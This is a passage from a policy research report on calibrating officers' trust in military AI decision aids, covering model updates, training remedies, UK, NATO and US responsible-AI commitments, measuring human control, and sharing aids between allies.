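T is the human's trust, S is how far the human and the AI share an understanding of the situation, and σ is the uncertainty of the environment. The three k values set how much each counts.

The researchers simulated an hour of planning for a cyberattack on an air-defence network in a city, where the attack might also cut off hospital systems. Trust and authority rose for the first half hour. Then trust collapsed, authority fell sharply, and the plan failed the proportionality test, which compares expected civilian harm with military advantage. The plan passed for only 44% of the hour, so the simulated team had to delay.

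The brake probably came so late because, with the published weights (0.45, 0.35 and 0.25) and an uncertainty of 0.35, the equation keeps raising authority until trust falls below about 0.19, even if shared understanding is zero. No people took part and the researchers chose the weights, so the simulation shows what follows from their assumptions, not how officers behave. Another published equation makes the human's workload fall faster when she does more of the work by hand, which is the opposite of what the text describes, so anyone reusing the model should check it first.

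Little evidence comes from studies with people. Maathuis and Cools cite a search-and-rescue experiment in which structured co-learning helped people understand their robot partner but did not necessarily improve the team's performance. Co-learning also carries a risk that ordinary training does not, because an aid that learns from an officer may copy her mistake when she wrongly overrules it. Each time the aid adapts, some of what she knows about it also becomes outdated.

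### When the model changes

A software update that makes an aid more accurate can make the team less accurate. Suppose an officer has learned that her aid often mislabels low-flying helicopters, so she checks every helicopter label, corrects any errors and accepts everything else. In 100 labels the aid makes ten errors, eight of them on helicopters. She corrects those eight, and the team gets 98 right. An update then reduces the aid's errors to six, but only one is on a helicopter and five are on transport aircraft. If she still checks only helicopter labels, she corrects one error, and the team gets 95 right.

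People are unlikely to adjust their trust quickly when a system changes. The position paper by Marusich and colleagues reviews evidence that trust depends heavily on its previous level, falls more after a failure than it rises after a success, and changes less as people gain experience. Most of this evidence comes from systems whose reliability stayed constant, so it gives little idea of how long people would take to adjust after an update.

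Giving the new version a different name may not help either. In a study of 45 people working with reconnaissance photographs, Duan and colleagues found that users can carry trust learned from one AI over to another. But in one experiment that the position paper cites, prompting people when they seemed to rely on a system too much or too little helped them to adjust.

Before releasing an update, engineers can compare the errors of the old and new versions on the same recorded aircraft and check the confidence figures again. Officers can then practise on the cases where the versions differ, which takes far less time than repeating the whole course. Commanders may want to postpone updates during an operation, unless the old version has a dangerous fault. In a coalition, two ships may be running different versions, and an officer who moves between them needs to know which version she is using.

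### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed confidence | A small gain in accuracy; much of the benefit of advice disappears if the figures are wrong | Regular checks against the hit rate | Civilians predicting outcomes for individuals or naming cities |
| Explanations | They help when the advice is right and can mislead when it is wrong | Reading time and false reassurance | Radiologists, psychiatrists and other civilians; Israeli personnel for acceptance only |
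| Evidence that users can check | Less over-reliance when checking is easier than doing the task | Checking time and access to sources | Civilians solving mazes |
| Answering first | Less reliance on wrong advice in one study, no benefit in another | Time for two answers, and users' goodwill | Civilians choosing ingredients or judging psychiatric risk |
| Reminders, highlighting and hidden answers | Less over-reliance, but generally no better appropriate reliance | Extra effort, and warnings that users learn to ignore | Civilians with language-model advice |
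| Practice with feedback | Better use of uncertainty displays; feedback about trust did not help | Trainers, simulators and known errors | Civilians in laboratory tasks; no results yet from the US Army's live exercise |
| General AI education | No clear protection against wrong advice | Course time | Civilians and West Point cadets |
| Training in the task itself | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted, but experts still make many errors | Longer training | Nurses, doctors and students |
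| Joint training | Better understanding, but not necessarily better performance | Shared exercises and a system that keeps changing | A search-and-rescue experiment and a military simulation without people |
| Retraining after an update | Indirect, from evidence that trust lags behind reliability | Repeated after every significant update | Laboratory studies of trust, mostly with unchanging systems |

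## Whether the evidence meets responsible-AI commitments and can be shared between allies

Allied governments have promised that their military AI will be reliable, understandable, accountable and under human control. None of the main documents sets a limit on how often users may follow wrong advice, so trial planners have to turn each promise into something they can measure.

### What governments have promised

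NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability, the closest of these to human control, means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US launched in 2023, is not legally binding. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Under one passage, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The passage does not mention algorithm aversion. A state could therefore satisfy the wording with a course that taught officers to doubt all AI advice, even if they then rejected far more correct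 advice than before.

The UK's rules, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), are much more detailed. They cover aids that develop courses of action as well as robots and weapons, and they separate what staff must do from what they should do. The cover note describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

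Australian defence scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021. Its questions for developers cover who is responsible for the AI, how people control it, why anyone should trust it, whether its use is lawful and how it records its actions. They are useful for planning a trial, but the method is guidance rather than binding policy. *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, a 2026 article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, urges the Australian forces to write explicit doctrine on when a person must intervene.

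American policy was changing quickly in late 2026. A Pentagon directive requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive covers weapons, so an aid that only advises may fall outside it. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* (The Straits Times) reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update this policy, so anyone planning a trial should check which version applies. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating too, because there is no agreement on what an autonomous weapon is.

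The Pentagon also wants to move faster. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a 30 September memo with plans for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027 and a buying process built on rapid testing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that another memo two months later set near-term deadlines for the command.

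### Reliability

In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence requires teams to set performance targets for the AI in its operating context and to show that the AI meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where the AI supports or replaces existing work, a team may argue that the new arrangement is at least as good overall as the old one. For a decision aid, the team then has to compare officers' accuracy with the aid to their accuracy without it.

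The rule on targets refers to "AI components", so a team could meet its literal wording by testing only the software. However, a separate rule says teams must set human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria, and a target such as "officers catch at least 60% of wrong labels" belongs there. The ministry also requires tests at and beyond the limits of the conditions the AI was designed for. In those tests, the model should fail safely, the screen should show that the aid can't handle the conditions reliably, and the officer should notice.

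High accuracy on recordings made in good weather is weak evidence of reliability, and so is a user trial that includes very few wrong labels. If officers reject all 20 wrong labels they see, their true rate of accepting wrong labels could still be as high as 14%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 wrong labels, all rejected.

### Understanding

The Ministry of Defence accepts that nobody may be able to explain how a machine-learning system reached a particular decision. It relies instead on testing the system's overall performance and giving each group the understanding its role requires. An air-defence officer, for example, needs to know that the system confuses transport aircraft with bombers at long range, but has little use for the network's internal weights.

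The model therefore has to produce confidence figures that match how often it is right, and the interface has to present them so that the officer can read them correctly in the time available. Researchers can test the officer's understanding by showing her a situation before the label appears and asking whether she expects the aid to get it right. If her predictions are no better than chance, she doesn't understand when the aid is likely to be right, even if she can describe it well. The ministry wants training to help users calibrate their trust and to include unusual cases that force the team to return to manual work. To find out whether a course achieves this, researchers would measure how often officers follow wrong advice and reject right advice before and after the course.

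Attendance records and comments that explanations were clear are much weaker evidence. *Principles into Practice*, a discussion card from a project with Dstl, cites the British requirement for suitably qualified and experienced staff as a way to ensure they understand a system's limits. Qualifications are easy to audit, but the West Point results give little reason to assume that people who know more about AI will follow wrong advice less often.

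### Accountability

British teams must identify who is responsible at each stage of an AI system's life, and must show that no gap in accountability opens between people and machines. Naming a responsible officer is only a start, because she also needs the authority, time and information to make the decision she will answer for. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence says that when an AI advises an operator, teams should identify the operator's other sources of information, to show how much influence the AI may have. The Patriot crew in Kuwait, for example, had almost no other sources.

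For each decision, the system should log the software version, the model's label and confidence score, what was on the screen, what the officer opened and when she answered. A trial team can test the log by planting an error, letting a crew act on it, and giving the records to an investigator who was not there. If the investigator can't tell whether the model, the display or the officer failed, the log is inadequate.

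Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. That may be reasonable for a routine memo, but if the ministry managed a targeting aid the same way, it could not tell whether an error came from one officer's carelessness or from a fault that many officers had encountered.

### Human control

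A claim that a person reviewed every target is weak evidence of human control. Suppose an aid recommends 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewing officer rejects ten. Even if all ten were wrong, she approved the other 40 errors and caught only 20%. An officer with perfect judgement would still approve 950 targets, so a high approval rate alone does not show that the review failed. A trial has to measure the share of errors the officer catches at the pace and workload of real operations.

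War on the Rocks distinguishes nominal review from meaningful, informed control, and gives an American strike on a school in Iran as a possible example of nominal review. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from outdated data, and the people overseeing it did not catch the error. If that account is right, more time to review the target might not have helped them without a newer source to check it against.

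The interface determines what the officer's decision can achieve. Researchers should test whether pressing "reject" stops the action, how quickly it does so, and what happens if the officer presses nothing. They should also switch the aid off halfway through a run to see whether the crew can still do the job. These tests are needed because a film of an operator pressing "approve" does not show any of these results.

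The revised American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, would need a different kind of trial. The Straits Times reports that it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a human initiates them. An officer who monitors relies on the system by not intervening, so the important errors are the wrong actions she fails to stop. Results from officers who accepted or rejected labels one at a time would not reliably predict how well she would catch those errors.

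### An American aid in a British or Canadian unit

JSP 936 contains no rule that an ally's test results count automatically. Before a British unit uses foreign AI, its organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that the AI meets British policy, and someone must provide a statement of ethical assurance. The Ministry of Defence also requires staff to analyse any difference between the system the AI was tested on and the one it will run on.

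The Pentagon has a more permissive rule, but it covers only counter-drone equipment and applies only within the US government. According to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of an official release, the armed services will not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. (The Pentagon reissued the memo in November, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.) Allies could sensibly borrow that test for decision aids if they counted a change of users as a material change. The memo gives some support for doing so because, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it treats delivering a system as a success only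 if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which depends partly on their training.

Suppose American officers have tested an aid that labels 90% of aircraft correctly. They decided correctly after 95% of its right labels and 60% of its wrong ones, so they scored 91.5% with the aid, compared with 86% alone. The US then offers the aid to a British unit whose officers already score 90% alone. If they use it as the Americans did, they will gain 1.5 percentage points. If they have had a shorter course and do as well as the Americans on right labels but correct only 40% of the wrong ones, they will score 89.5%, slightly worse than without the aid. They would need to correct 45% of the wrong labels to break even.

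A quick check can detect a large drop. If ten British officers each label 100 aircraft, they will see about 100 wrong labels in total. At ten seconds per aircraft, the session takes each officer less than 20 minutes. The result will be accurate to within roughly ten percentage points at best, which is enough to tell 60% from 40% but not to confirm a gain of 1.5 points in overall accuracy. Confirming that gain would take several thousand decisions with the aid and without it.

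The table sets out, as a suggestion, when such a check would do for a British or Canadian unit.

| What changes | A smaller check is enough if | The unit needs a new trial if |
|---|---|---|
| Users | They do the same job and have similar experience | They have a different job, or much more or less skill |
| Training | They take the American course | The unit shortens or replaces the course |
| Language | They work comfortably in English and the screen stays the same | Engineers translate the screen, or the aid writes its advice in French |
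| Rules of engagement | The officer only identifies aircraft, and the rules affect someone else's later decision to fire | The rules change who decides, how long they have or what happens if they do nothing |
| Data | On the unit's own recordings, the aid makes the same kinds of error equally often | Errors become more common or move to other aircraft |
| Hardware | The same inputs produce the same labels at the same speed | Labels arrive later, or the display is different |
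| Software version | The old and new versions make mistakes on the same cases | The new version makes mistakes that users have not learned to expect |

Engineers can run the checks on data, hardware and software by replaying recordings, without taking officers away from their work. Users must take part whenever a change affects what they see, know or are allowed to do. British rules go further for updates and require teams to involve users in testing new software and retrained models. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, later ministry guidance also stresses that business, technical and user groups should all be represented, so that testing covers operational as well as technical needs.

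Small changes can add up to a large one. A label that arrives two seconds late may not matter to an American crew, and a French-speaking Canadian may manage with an English display if she has time to read it. If she faces both, they could use up most of her ten seconds. The check should therefore include all the changes at once, on the unit's own equipment.

The American laboratory can make this easier by handing over the individual decisions, the aid's errors sorted by type, the screens, the course and the officers' scores without the aid. The British could not tell from averages alone which errors to replay. The laboratory or the company that built the model may refuse. War on the Rocks notes that British evaluators' access to leading American models currently depends on trust and goodwill. Even so, a unit that has the aid can run its own recordings through it and watch its own officers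 use it, because neither test requires access to the model's internals.

### Identical models on different platforms

Two articles from 2026 argue that allies could install the same model and still get different behaviour. Neither reports a trial in which this happened.

The opinion article *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*, in Eurasia Review, describes a hypothetical case in which two uncrewed systems must each complete a check before recommending that a sensor track be passed on. One computer finishes in time, but the other is busier or hotter, so it misses the deadline and follows its backup procedure. The systems act differently even though both run approved software and nobody has hacked them. A good backup procedure would have the system wait or ask a person, but a bad one might let the unchecked recommendation through.

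The article's main evidence is an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab. Researchers gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times with its randomness setting at zero and got 80 different texts, because the order of the arithmetic depended on how the computer grouped requests. When they removed the grouping effect, all 1,000 texts matched. The experiment had nothing to do with weapons, and the article accepts that different wording is usually harmless, but the result shows that two ships with identical model files can't assume they will get identical outputs.

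Agreement between platforms does not prove that an answer is right. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program on a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. An officer who sees the same label from three allied ships should therefore be wary of counting it as three independent confirmations, especially if all three ships run the same model.

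The proposed remedy is to replay the same mission on each ally's hardware while varying the load, power and timing, and to check that the system never gains a permission it should not have. This seems worth doing, since it needs no new organisation and no exchange of secret mission data. For a decision aid, engineers should also record when each label appears and whether its confidence figure changes, because a delay of a few seconds could leave the officer no time to check the label.

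The Australian Institute of International Affairs article is about AI equipment for undersea drones, which the AUKUS partners expect to start delivering in 2027. It argues that Australia, the UK and the US certify software differently, and that systems may behave differently if the partners share data unevenly. The second point also applies to an aid that one ally has retrained on its own recordings, because the two countries then have different models, even if they use the same name for both.

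### Whose rules apply

Allies may also disagree about what a system is allowed to do. Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has standardised its machines but not the authority under which they act. In his example, one ally requires a person to authorise each attack, a second allows automatic attacks within an area approved in advance, and a third treats the same action as routine self-defence. If their systems share a network, responsibility for a strike could lie with the state that fired, the state whose sensors found the target or the commander who set the network's threshold.

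Allied policies do differ. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that work entirely without human control, while the US permits them subject to appropriate human judgment. The US also rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British ministry uses. But Oktenli gives no case in which allied systems have conflicted in this way, and he accepts that the problem is not yet a crisis.

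He proposes that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form, and that a shared system apply the strictest one and log its choice. He also proposes including such disagreements in exercises. Applying the strictest threshold would protect a cautious ally from joining a strike it had forbidden, but it could also leave a ship undefended if approval could not arrive before the missile. An exception for self-defence would help only if the allies agreed on what counts as self-defence, and in his example they do not.

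Decision aids pose a narrower problem, because a person still decides and can follow her own nation's rules. The Ministry of Defence promises to apply British law and ethics to any AI it uses abroad. However, an ally's rules may already have shaped the advice a British officer receives. If an American headquarters has set an aid to list every target above 70% confidence and her own commander would accept only those above 90%, she may unknowingly approve targets that fall below her commander's threshold. Researchers could test this by giving officers the same list with and without the threshold shown. Such cases will probably become more common as the UK builds its Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the forces. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* expects it to strengthen the ability to work with NATO.

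War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* urges allied governments to agree which judgements to leave to humans before they fully integrate these systems. But national positions are still changing. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

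### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Critics argue that the public has no good way of knowing whether people really control these systems. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, points to secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. A second article, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, nobody, including the ministry, can find out how many wrong targets got past the people reviewing them.

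Some of the rules are also not public. *Supporting Resources*, from the same project with Dstl as the discussion card, describes the second part of JSP 936 as an ethical risk assessment toolkit that was not available to the public. The Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine without announcing it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

Vague wording makes the commitments harder to test. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* (2026) describes contracts with 26 companies for Asgard, a British programme to speed up targeting. Critics expect the programme to cause more civilian casualties. The ministry says it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon" and that there must be "context-appropriate human involvement". That phrase could cover anything from a two-second click to a ten-minute review with independent evidence.

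The Ministry of Defence replies that it has built the checks into its own organisation. Each major part of the department must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and its board must send a senior civil servant a yearly statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. Officials refer the most serious risks to the top of the department and, in exceptional cases, to ministers. The ministry has also published a report on these officers' work and promises as much transparency as security allows. The Pentagon said in June 2026 that its new AI tools for commanders would not select or strike targets on their own.

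These procedures give insiders a way to stop a bad system, and the ministry has good reasons to hide the conditions in which its officers make mistakes. But one part of the department sends the statements to another, so they can reassure outsiders only if someone independent sees the evidence. The ministry could publish more without helping an enemy, including the pass mark it set before a trial, the number of users, the share of wrong advice they caught on an unclassified version of the task, and the name of the body that checked the result.

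An ally that receives the aid is better placed than the public to check claims about it, because it can repeat the test with its own officers. A British trial that contradicted an American one would be a rare independent check on a classified claim. Others probably wouldn't hear about it, since allies have little to gain from publicising each other's failures.
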